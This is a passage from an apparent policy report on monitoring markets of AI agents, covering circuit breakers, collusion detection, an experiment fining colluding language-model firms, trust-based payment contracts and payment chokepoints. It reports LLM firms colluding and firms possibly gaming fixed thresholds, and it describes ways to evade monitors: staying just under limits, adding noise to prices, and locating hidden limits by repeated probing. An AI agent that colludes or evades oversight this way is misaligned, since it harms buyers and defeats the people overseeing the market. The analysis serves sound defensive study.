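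American stock exchanges have long had market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading when an index falls by 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) notes that equivalents on blockchains are rare, and proposes one that tightens withdrawal limits gradually instead of stopping everything. In a replay of 547 days of past data, this design reduced the worst insolvency by 73 percent. But the traders in that data had no chance to adapt to the rule.

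In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers for a whole economy of agents. Monitors would watch for warning signs such as a jump in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity until somebody had analysed the problem.

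Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny fee on every interaction between agents, to discourage automated spam and reduce the risk of flash crashes. At a tenth of a cent, a translator that exchanged 20 messages with a buyer would pay 2 cents, while an agent that sent a million requests would pay $1,000. Unlike limits on ownership, the fee doesn't require anyone to know who owns each address, because splitting the requests among a thousand addresses would not reduce the bill. Agents could avoid the fee by communicating outside the system. It would also do little about high prices, since two sellers can keep charging 130 without sending many messages. They acknowledge that such fees have risks and downsides.

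### Contracts that ignore the oracle

A published index has no effect on a contract whose code doesn't read it. If one marketplace charges dominant owners a higher fee, those owners can move to one that doesn't, and they have the strongest reason to do so. The marketplace they leave may then look healthier even though the market as a whole hasn't changed.

Even when the managers of different lending contracts all want to act, each has to do so separately. In April 2026, an attacker obtained a large amount of the token rsETH, whose backing then became doubtful. Aave froze its rsETH markets, and The Defiant (2026) reports that three other systems, SparkLend, Fluid and Upshift, also paused or froze the token. Any lending contract whose managers were slower would have kept accepting it.

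Programmers can easily add an oracle to a new contract, but adding one to an existing contract requires an upgrade key, which brings risks. The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* says that ERC-7265 suits systems whose governance can upgrade them. A contract that nobody can change can use only the oracles its authors planned for.

### Staying just below the limit

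Suppose a thief knows that a pool's breaker trips when a quarter of its money leaves within four hours. The thief takes 24 percent, waits for the next period and takes 24 percent of what remains. After four rounds, about a third of the money is left. The breaker is still useful, because a theft that might have taken seconds now takes at least twelve hours. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 52 emergency interventions on blockchains in detail. Small groups with the necessary keys contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes, and appointed committees took 60 to 90 minutes. Either could stop such a thief after the first round if somebody noticed the theft.

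A cartel that profits gradually is less likely to be caught. If an oracle flags sellers whose prices have a correlation above 0.80, colluding sellers can add enough random variation to keep the correlation at 0.75. People also have less reason to investigate, because nobody loses a large sum at once.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents. This fits poorly with smart contracts, whose code and stored values are public. The operators could keep the limit in their own software and publish only a verdict, but the parties would then have to accept a rule they couldn't read. LlamaRisk made the same complaint about Aave's oracles. Agents could also find the limit by experiment. If it lies between 0 and 100 percent, an agent using disposable addresses could halve the range with each attempt and locate the limit to within one percentage point in seven tries.

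### When a halt starts the rush

Depositors can adapt to a circuit breaker too. Suppose a pool holds $100 million, its breaker halts withdrawals once they total $25 million, and $20 million has already left. An agent with money in the pool knows only $5 million more can leave before the halt. It may believe the pool is sound, but withdrawing costs a few cents and waiting could lock up its money for days. If enough agents reason this way, their withdrawals will trip the breaker.

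China's stock exchanges had this problem in January 2016. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index fell 5 percent and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. On 7 January, the market reached the first limit within about a quarter of an hour. It reached the second about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rules that evening.

The rsETH attack led to a large run on Aave, although the freeze was probably not its main cause. The attacker had taken tokens worth $292 million from a bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains, and used most of them as collateral to borrow ether from Aave. Delphi Digital says depositors fled because they feared a share of the losses. That fear was reasonable, as estimates of the bad debt ranged from $177 million to $236 million. Within hours, borrowers had taken all the ether and the main stablecoins, so nobody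 else could withdraw until somebody repaid a loan or deposited more. Some of the trapped ether depositors had borrowed stablecoins against their deposits as a way to get money out, which helped to empty the stablecoin pools.

*AgentBank* (2026) examined 64 large stablecoin pools and found that 14 of them, on seven blockchains, effectively froze that month. It also modelled a run in which depositors bid fees to withdraw first. The largest tenth of depositors recovered 92 to 98 percent of their money after fees, while 46 to 75 percent of the automated depositors lost more than half of theirs. An agent that reacts within a second may therefore still fail to get its money out, because others can react just as quickly and bid higher fees.

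A fee on withdrawals may work better than a halt. Suppose a pool has to sell assets at a 5 percent loss to repay people who want their money at once. If those who leave pay the 5 percent, those who stay lose nothing and have less reason to join the rush. In *AgentBank*'s tests, a liquidity fee removed the run in every case. But that result comes from a model and doesn't show what depositors would do if they believed the money was already gone, as many did in April.

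Halting less of the market also limits the damage. Elem and Talmon found that narrow interventions, such as freezing one account or one function, contained problems at least as well as halting a whole system or blockchain and were slightly faster at the median. The sample is small, and people may choose narrow measures for problems that are easier to contain. Even so, a mistaken freeze of one account is easier to correct than a mistaken halt of a whole market.

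A breaker can also interfere with another safeguard. After the March failure, Aave's users asked for a breaker that would pause liquidations whenever the oracle's price fell unusually far below the market price. Chaos Labs replied that CAPO sometimes has to value a token below its market price, because someone may have manipulated the market price.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose an oracle tests all 1,000,000 pairs of agents in a market for collusion, and 100 of those pairs collude. The test catches 99 percent of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, which is far more accurate than anything researchers have shown for AI agents.

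1. Of the 100 colluding pairs, the test flags 99.
2. Of the 999,900 honest pairs, it flags 1 percent, or 9,999.
3. It therefore flags 10,098 pairs, and 99 divided by 10,098 is about 1 percent.

About 99 flags in 100 are false because collusion is rare in this example. If 10,000 pairs colluded instead of 100, the same test would produce 9,900 true flags and 9,900 false ones, so half the flags would be right. Nobody knows what proportion of pairs collude in any agent market, so the operators couldn't tell how far to trust the flags.

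A market of just 1,415 agents contains about a million pairs. Each agent belongs to 1,414 of them, so if the false flags fell at random, an honest agent would receive about 14. A rule that took the bond of every flagged agent would therefore take nearly every bond in the market, or about $85,000 if each bond were $60. At most 200 agents could belong to the 100 colluding pairs, so more than 1,200 would be innocent.

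Delaying payments to the same agents costs much less. Suppose the contracts hold each flagged agent's next $100 fee for one extra day. At 5 percent interest, the delay costs each agent about 1.4 cents, or roughly $20 across the whole market. That is tolerable even if nearly all the affected agents are innocent, and it gives someone a day to investigate. The delay won't deter a cartel by itself, so its value depends on the investigation.

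Investigating all 10,098 pairs at $200 each would cost about $2 million, or more than $20,000 for each colluding pair found. Further tests can first reduce the number of pairs to investigate. The figures in the table hold if each test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the other tests' errors.

| Tests that flag the pair | Colluding pairs left | Honest pairs left | Share of flags that are right |
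|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

After two tests, the investigation would cost about $40,000, or roughly $400 for each colluding pair. But this estimate depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes, which is hard to achieve when they all use the same prices. Honest sellers with the same model or supplier will tend to move together in every test, as many Ethereum builders did even in the longest records. A useful second test would have to use something other than prices, such as the sellers' messages.

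Looking for groups of flagged agents also helps. If the colluding pairs come mostly from a single ring of about 15 agents, nearly every pair of its members will be flagged, which random errors would almost never produce. But honest agents that share a model could form the same sort of group, so this pattern calls for an investigation before anyone loses a bond.

A ruling by the AI overseer that Tomašev and colleagues propose would be a better basis for forfeiture than a statistical flag. But an overseer that examined 10,098 pairs and wrongly convicted 1 percent of the honest ones would still convict about 100 honest pairs, along with about 98 that had colluded. A contract could return a wrongly taken bond only if it allowed appeals and still held the money.

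Even when an oracle correctly reports a market-wide problem, there may be no agent to punish. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. In the chain of forced sales described earlier, each sale followed terms that the borrower had accepted. A correct report of such a cascade would justify slowing the sales, but not taking any particular agent's bond.

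Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treats circuit breakers as a problem of control under partial observation, in which whoever operates the breaker has incomplete information about the system. It then makes sense to start with measures that are easy to reverse and save severe ones for stronger evidence. A temporary pause is one such measure. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that the CircuitBreaker contract of Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users, lets a designated party pause a protected contract only for a limited time. A contract can enforce that time limit on its own, but a person still has to decide whether flagged sellers colluded, and will often need records that only the sellers or their marketplace hold.

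## Can the protocol or a market operator do the monitoring?

A marketplace that already holds its sellers' records could look for collusion itself instead of waiting for an oracle. Several other services handle many agents' business at once. To act as a monitor, such a service needs data on enough of the market to recognise a problem, and some way to stop it.

### Six places to watch from

| Who | What they see | What they can stop | How an agent can leave |
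|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of agent registries | Declared identities, ratings | Very little if anyone may register, though a search site can hide an entry | Register again, or trade unregistered |
| Facilitators | Payer, recipient, amount and time of each payment they submit | The submission of a payment | Use another facilitator, or none |
| Those who order a blockchain's transactions | Every transaction on that blockchain | A transaction's entry into the next block | Wait for someone else's block, or use another blockchain |
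| Stablecoin issuers | Every transfer of their token on the ledger | All use of the token by a chosen address | Swap into another token before the freeze |
| Marketplaces | Listings, prices, messages and often the work itself | Listings and payouts | Sell elsewhere, or deal with buyers directly |
| Banks, card networks and their regulators | Customers' checked names, payments in ordinary money | Accounts, and the exchange of tokens for ordinary money | Keep earning and spending in cryptocurrency |

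Suppose one company secretly owns the ten translation sellers, and all ten charge 130. The marketplace records the prices under ten different names. The company's bank has the company's real name and sees money arrive from a cryptocurrency exchange, but has no record of the translations. The stablecoin issuer can follow the tokens from the marketplace to the exchange, but no further, because the exchange's records are private. All three would have to share their data to see that one owner controls the market.

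Agents' payments still depend on a small number of companies, which makes monitoring easier. All the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base used USDC, so its issuer, Circle, could have frozen any payer's tokens. Coinbase alone runs the system that orders Base's transactions. If the operator refuses a user, designs of this kind usually let that user submit a transaction through Ethereum instead, with a delay of some hours.

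Operators know much less about the agents' owners. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

### An operator with full control

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested what an operator can achieve when it sees everything in a market and nobody can leave. They used the market from Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which two language-model firms decide how much to make of two goods, and both earn more if they divide the goods between them. In three of the six model pairings, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three paired different models from this group. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three sets of rules, or 90 runs per set.

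Under the first set, the firms simply pursued profit. Under the second, each firm's prompt also contained a written ban on collusion and market division, which nobody enforced. Under the third, the researchers published a governance graph, a file that lists every status a firm can have, what moves it from one status to another, and what each move costs. A program then applied the file:

1. In each round, the program checks the firms' past output against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change their output together or keep it nearly equal, for a good that one firm dominates, and for a firm that makes mostly one good.
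2. A firm that crosses the thresholds first receives a public warning.
3. If the pattern continues, the program fines the firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.
4. As a last resort, it suspends the firm for several rounds.
5. Warnings and suspensions expire. A firm can also earn a credit against its fines after two rounds in which the market looks healthier.

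Both firms receive a notice every round that explains their status and how to improve it. The program interferes with their choices of output only during a suspension.

The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm specialised more than 2.5 times as much as it would if each firm independently chose its best output.

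| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild collusion (1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate (2) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong (3) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance about once in 32 experiments. The written ban had no reliable effect. Under it, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

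The researchers explain the difference with a condition much like the one for a translator's bond. Collusion doesn't pay if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its expected size, is at least the extra profit. In Lin and colleagues' main setting, dividing the market raises a firm's profit by 356 a round, to 1,800. A fine of 35 percent of that profit is 630, so the program would have to catch the firm in at least 57 percent of rounds. A fine of 75 percent would lower that to 27 percent of rounds. A written ban carries no penalty, so it can work only on a model that obeys for some other reason.

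The threat did not keep the firms honest from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. It also refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. The firms also received notices with far more specific guidance than the written ban gave, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

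The grades are also a flawed measure of success because the researchers calculated them from concentration and specialisation, which are among the things the program penalises. A firm that learned to stay under the thresholds would also improve its grade. For two firms, the study's concentration index runs from 0.5 for equal shares to 1 for a monopoly, and a firm can get relief from fines once the index falls to 0.65. With Lin and colleagues' costs, independent firms would split each good about 64 to 36, but a split of 77 to 23 would still qualify for relief. The researchers acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds. Lower profits suggest that buyers gained something, but the profit figures may also reflect the fines.

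An ordinary program, not a smart contract, enforced the graph. A marketplace contract could apply the same penalties if it held both firms' bonds and received every sale. The market itself would be harder to reproduce, because it had exactly two firms, the operator knew both, all output was visible, and neither firm could trade elsewhere. The idea comes from *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, which argues that collusion can arise between agents that each pass an individual audit. The experiment supports the proposed remedy for a closed market whose members are known.

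### What a network-wide view adds

Banks have studied how much it helps a monitor to see beyond one institution. A money launderer may send stolen money through accounts at five banks, so that each bank sees one ordinary payment arrive and another leave, while somebody with all five banks' records can see the chain.

Project Aurora, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published in 2023, tested monitoring across institutions and borders on artificial payment data containing money laundering schemes. It detected up to three times as many schemes as the usual approach, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its own data, and produced up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. But Aurora also replaced the fixed rules with machine learning, so these figures overstate the effect of the broader monitoring alone.

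Project Hertha, by the BIS and the Bank of England, gives a more modest estimate. It used artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments to test what the operator of a payment system could add while knowing very little about the customers. With the operator's analysis, banks found 12 percent more accounts involved in crime than they did alone. The improvement was 26 percent for criminal behaviour that was new to the banks. The 2025 report presents the operator's analysis as a supplement to the banks' own checks.

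Both projects would probably work better on bank accounts than on agents' addresses, because banks check who their customers are and opening a thousand accounts under different names takes effort. Investigators also have past laundering cases that a model can learn from, while nobody has a comparable set of proven cases of collusion between AI agents. Laundering detection most closely resembles the search for common ownership, because money from ten secretly related sellers has to reach their owner. Tacit collusion between separate owners needs no such transfer, so even a complete map of payments could show no sign of it.

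### Limiting losses without identifying owners

A protocol may be able to limit the harm from Sybil identities without finding out who controls them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a smart contract that approves a payment only if enough trust connects the buyer to the seller. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. If A trusts C for 10 dollars and C trusts D for 10, A can pay D up to 10 along that route, even if the two have never met. An ordinary program finds the route, and the contract checks it.

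When a payment goes through, the contract reserves the trust along the route, so no other payment can use it at the same time. The seller receives its money at once. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds direct trust between buyer and seller. If the buyer reports bad work, the reserved trust is permanently lost.

Honest buyers can therefore have no more money at risk than the total trust that honest agents extend directly to dishonest ones. If two honest agents each trust a dishonest agent for 10 dollars, at most 20 dollars of honest agents' money can be at risk at any moment. The dishonest agents can create 10,000 identities and declare unlimited trust in each other, but every honest payment to any of them still has to use the same 20 dollars of trust. In tests, Zhang and colleagues compared this with systems that raise a seller's payment limit in line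 with its ratings or reported sales. With 10,000 false identities, the possible loss under those systems was 10,000 times as large as with one, while the maximum under AgentValve stayed the same.

The network has to start from a set of agents, called trust roots, that everyone accepts as honest. A new seller pays a fee and gets an equal amount of trust from a root, so newcomers can enter but false identities are no longer free. Whoever chooses the roots has some of the power of a market operator.

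Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust by falsely reporting bad work. The contract limits the damage by capping the length of a route. If a route can have at most ten links, a dishonest buyer can destroy at most nine dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it has paid to honest sellers.

The ceiling limits losses at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. If buyers don't notice a fault before the feedback deadline, the contract releases the trust as though nothing was wrong. Sellers who cheat buyers out of 20 dollars in each of ten periods could take 200 dollars in total. They can also work honestly for a while to earn more trust, then misuse all of it at once.

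The contract's fee for approving a payment between agents with direct trust is about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, or roughly three times as much gas as an ordinary token transfer. That would be reasonable for a $100 translation but too much for a one-cent weather forecast. There may also be too little trust between agents at first to support many payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions, and 44 percent of their test payments failed because the network could not carry enough money between the two parties by any route. In a larger artificial network with more links, nearly all payments succeeded.

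AgentValve would do nothing about the translation cartel. The cartel's members deliver good translations at 130, the buyers are satisfied, and each sale earns the seller more trust.

### Writing the monitor into the rules

In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang try to make monitoring part of the economy's constitution. Agents vote on the contracts that govern them, software carries out the work, and people judge violations. A human panel can freeze all of a principal's registered agents, so the principal can't avoid a penalty by switching from one to another.

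The design also looks for agents that vote together. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the design treats groups with unusually similar rankings as suspect. With 20 proposals, five independent agents would almost never submit the same full ranking. But Ruan and Zhang accept that the method may miss small groups, and that a group that coordinates only on the most important votes may escape detection indefinitely. Their planned test uses five agents with identical rankings, which is the easiest case to detect.

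Four official agents, called clerks, register identities, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. The design assumes all four are trustworthy. If a clerk registered false owners, the freeze and the penalties would apply to the wrong people. If the human judges and most of the agents became corrupt together, the design would have no defence left.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, Ruan and Zhang's main experiment was still under way and they reported no results from it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a much larger system built around the same ideas, with its own token called $NETX. This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its author works for the foundation behind the system, so its claims need independent tests. The useful idea so far is the separation of powers, because an operator that writes the rules, enforces them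 and hears the appeals is hard to correct.

### Supervisors and payment chokepoints

Public authorities, rather than a private operator, could monitor the market. In 2019, Raphael Auer, an economist at the BIS, proposed one way to do this, called embedded supervision. A financial supervisor usually waits for firms to compile and send reports. If the firms' assets and debts are tokens on a shared ledger, the supervisor can instead use the ledger to calculate whether each firm follows the rules. This saves money, particularly for small firms.

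For this to work, Auer argued, the law has to connect the tokens to real assets and the addresses to real firms. The ledger must be too expensive to rewrite, even for a firm that wants to deceive its supervisor. If rewriting the last hour of records cost $5 million and helped a firm avoid an $8 million penalty, the supervisor could not rely on them. Supervision can therefore give someone a new reason to attack the ledger. Auer had in mind financial firms whose names a supervisor knows. If the agents were anonymous, the supervisor would find it as hard as any other analyst to work out who owns what.

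Payment companies could supply some of the missing names. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton, who works in payments at the Bank of England but gives only his own views, argues that access to money is one of the best places to control AI agents after their release. Payments are easy to measure, and most pass through a few large companies that already check customers and block illegal transfers. If an agent relies on those companies, cutting off its access works much like an off switch, and authorities can restore access if their fears prove exaggerated.

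Denton suggests five possible measures:

- People would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
- Companies would manage more strictly the software interfaces through which agents make payments.
- Agents' wallets would have limits on what they may buy or how much they may spend.
- Payment companies would flag unusual activity by agents and pass it on for review.
- Authorities would prepare in advance to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

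Spending limits would be the easiest to introduce. Denton mentions an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist using it, which a $20 limit would have prevented. Registration is harder to enforce. Honest owners would face the limits, but others could claim that their agents' wallets belonged to people, and payment records alone would not disprove the claim.

Denton argues that even with cryptocurrency, most economic activity still depends on regulated finance, because agents or their owners eventually need to exchange tokens for ordinary money. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can then become chokepoints too. This argument is convincing for a company that has to pay rent and salaries, but less so for an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on computing power and other agents' services. Its owner has less need for an exchange as more of what the agent buys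 can be paid for in tokens.

### When validators froze stolen money

On 22 May 2025, an attacker used a programming error to take about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators, who run the computers that agree on new transactions, then froze the remaining $162 million or so by refusing to process anything from the attacker's two addresses.

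Validators with more than 90 percent of the voting power later voted to take the money back, and a software update let the blockchain move the tokens without the attacker's signature. Cetus used the recovered money to repay its users.

The freeze worked because Sui had only a little over a hundred validators, they could agree within hours, and everybody knew which addresses held the stolen money. The validators could not freeze the money that had crossed to Ethereum. With a hidden cartel, they would not know which addresses to freeze.

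The same power weakens the execution guarantee. Few people would object to using it against a thief, but an agent with money in an escrow contract on Sui now has to consider that a large majority of validators could move its money too.

### Open markets have no operator by default

Reid and colleagues divide agent systems by how much governance their members share. When several organisations join a platform with agreed rules, its operator can map which agents deal with each other and look for suspicious clusters. In an open environment, no platform sits between the agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that, by default, no one there has the view of interactions that monitoring requires, and no operator exists to maintain the monitoring.

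This conclusion is weaker for payments on a public ledger, because anyone can examine the transfers and a few companies can block some of them. But nobody has a duty to combine what the different companies know.

Someone would also have to issue identities that others trust. The technical standards are ready, but no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this role with that of Let's Encrypt, a free service that gives websites security certificates and helped make encrypted connections normal. Nobody has the funding and authority to do the same for agents. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult when its issuer isn't in contact with everyone who might rely on it.

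An emergency halt across many platforms has similar problems. Nobody has brought the platforms' operators together to plan one, and it is unclear what legal protection the operators would have if the interruption cost honest users money. Reid and colleagues mention partial, early-stage alternatives, such as having organisations voluntarily share statistics without handing over all their records.

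*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes markets that are not fully open, which would avoid part of this problem. Agents would trade in a controlled environment, separate from the internet and ordinary finance. They would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check their actions before these affected the real world. The market's operator would have a wide view of the agents' activity, but human checks on every payment would remove much of the speed that makes agents useful.

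The closed market is part of a defence with four layers: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be sufficient. If each layer missed one harmful event in five and their failures were independent, fewer than two events in 1,000 would get past all four. But if every layer relied on the same register of owners, and a principal had given it false information, they could all fail together. The layers therefore need different sources of information, such as sales records from a marketplace, names from a bank and messages from the agents' developers.

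### What people object to

Anyone who can block a cartel can also block a competitor or a political opponent. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where money came from, and Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses. Many of the services that pass new blocks to Ethereum's validators also began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions, and by late that year the services doing so supplied nearly four-fifths of Ethereum's blocks. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the contracts that nobody could change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, more than two years after imposing them.

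Screening by most of the network delayed these transactions but did not stop them. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If four blocks in five exclude a transaction, it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute. When a stablecoin issuer freezes an address, the token's contract blocks every transfer from it. Because this power is so strong, issuers should publish their reasons, limit how long a freeze lasts and offer a quick appeal, which would also make honest mistakes easier to correct.

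Privacy is a second concern, because a monitor with every seller's prices and customers holds valuable business secrets. If these leaked to the sellers, collusion could become easier, because each seller could check whether the others had cut prices. The monitor doesn't always need the full records. Aurora tested encryption and methods that let banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' data, and Hertha's operator worked with very little information about each account. A marketplace could give a regulator each owner's share of sales without naming the customers. An investigator who had to prove collusion would still need to see actual prices and messages.

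The operator may also prefer not to find a cartel. A marketplace that takes 5 percent of each sale earns 5 dollars on a translation priced at 100 dollars and 6.50 dollars on one priced at 130, so a cartel that raises prices also raises the marketplace's income as long as buyers don't leave. Coinbase released x402, runs the Bazaar catalogue and orders Base's transactions. A company with that many roles in agent payments could favour its own services while appearing to enforce neutral rules. The public rules and permanent log in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment would help outsiders check an operator's decisions, but they would not reveal a cartel that the operator chose not to look for. Finding one would take an outside auditor with access to the marketplace's records.

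Agents can avoid monitoring by moving to another marketplace, token or blockchain. An agent can easily create an address elsewhere, but bringing its customers is harder. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations set their agents to deal only through infrastructure they trust. Suppose a translator in a monitored market sells ten jobs a week at 100 and earns 40 on each, or 400 in total. In an unmonitored market it could charge 130 and earn 70 on each, so it would need at least six jobs a week to gain by moving. It will stay if most buyers' agents refuse to trade there.
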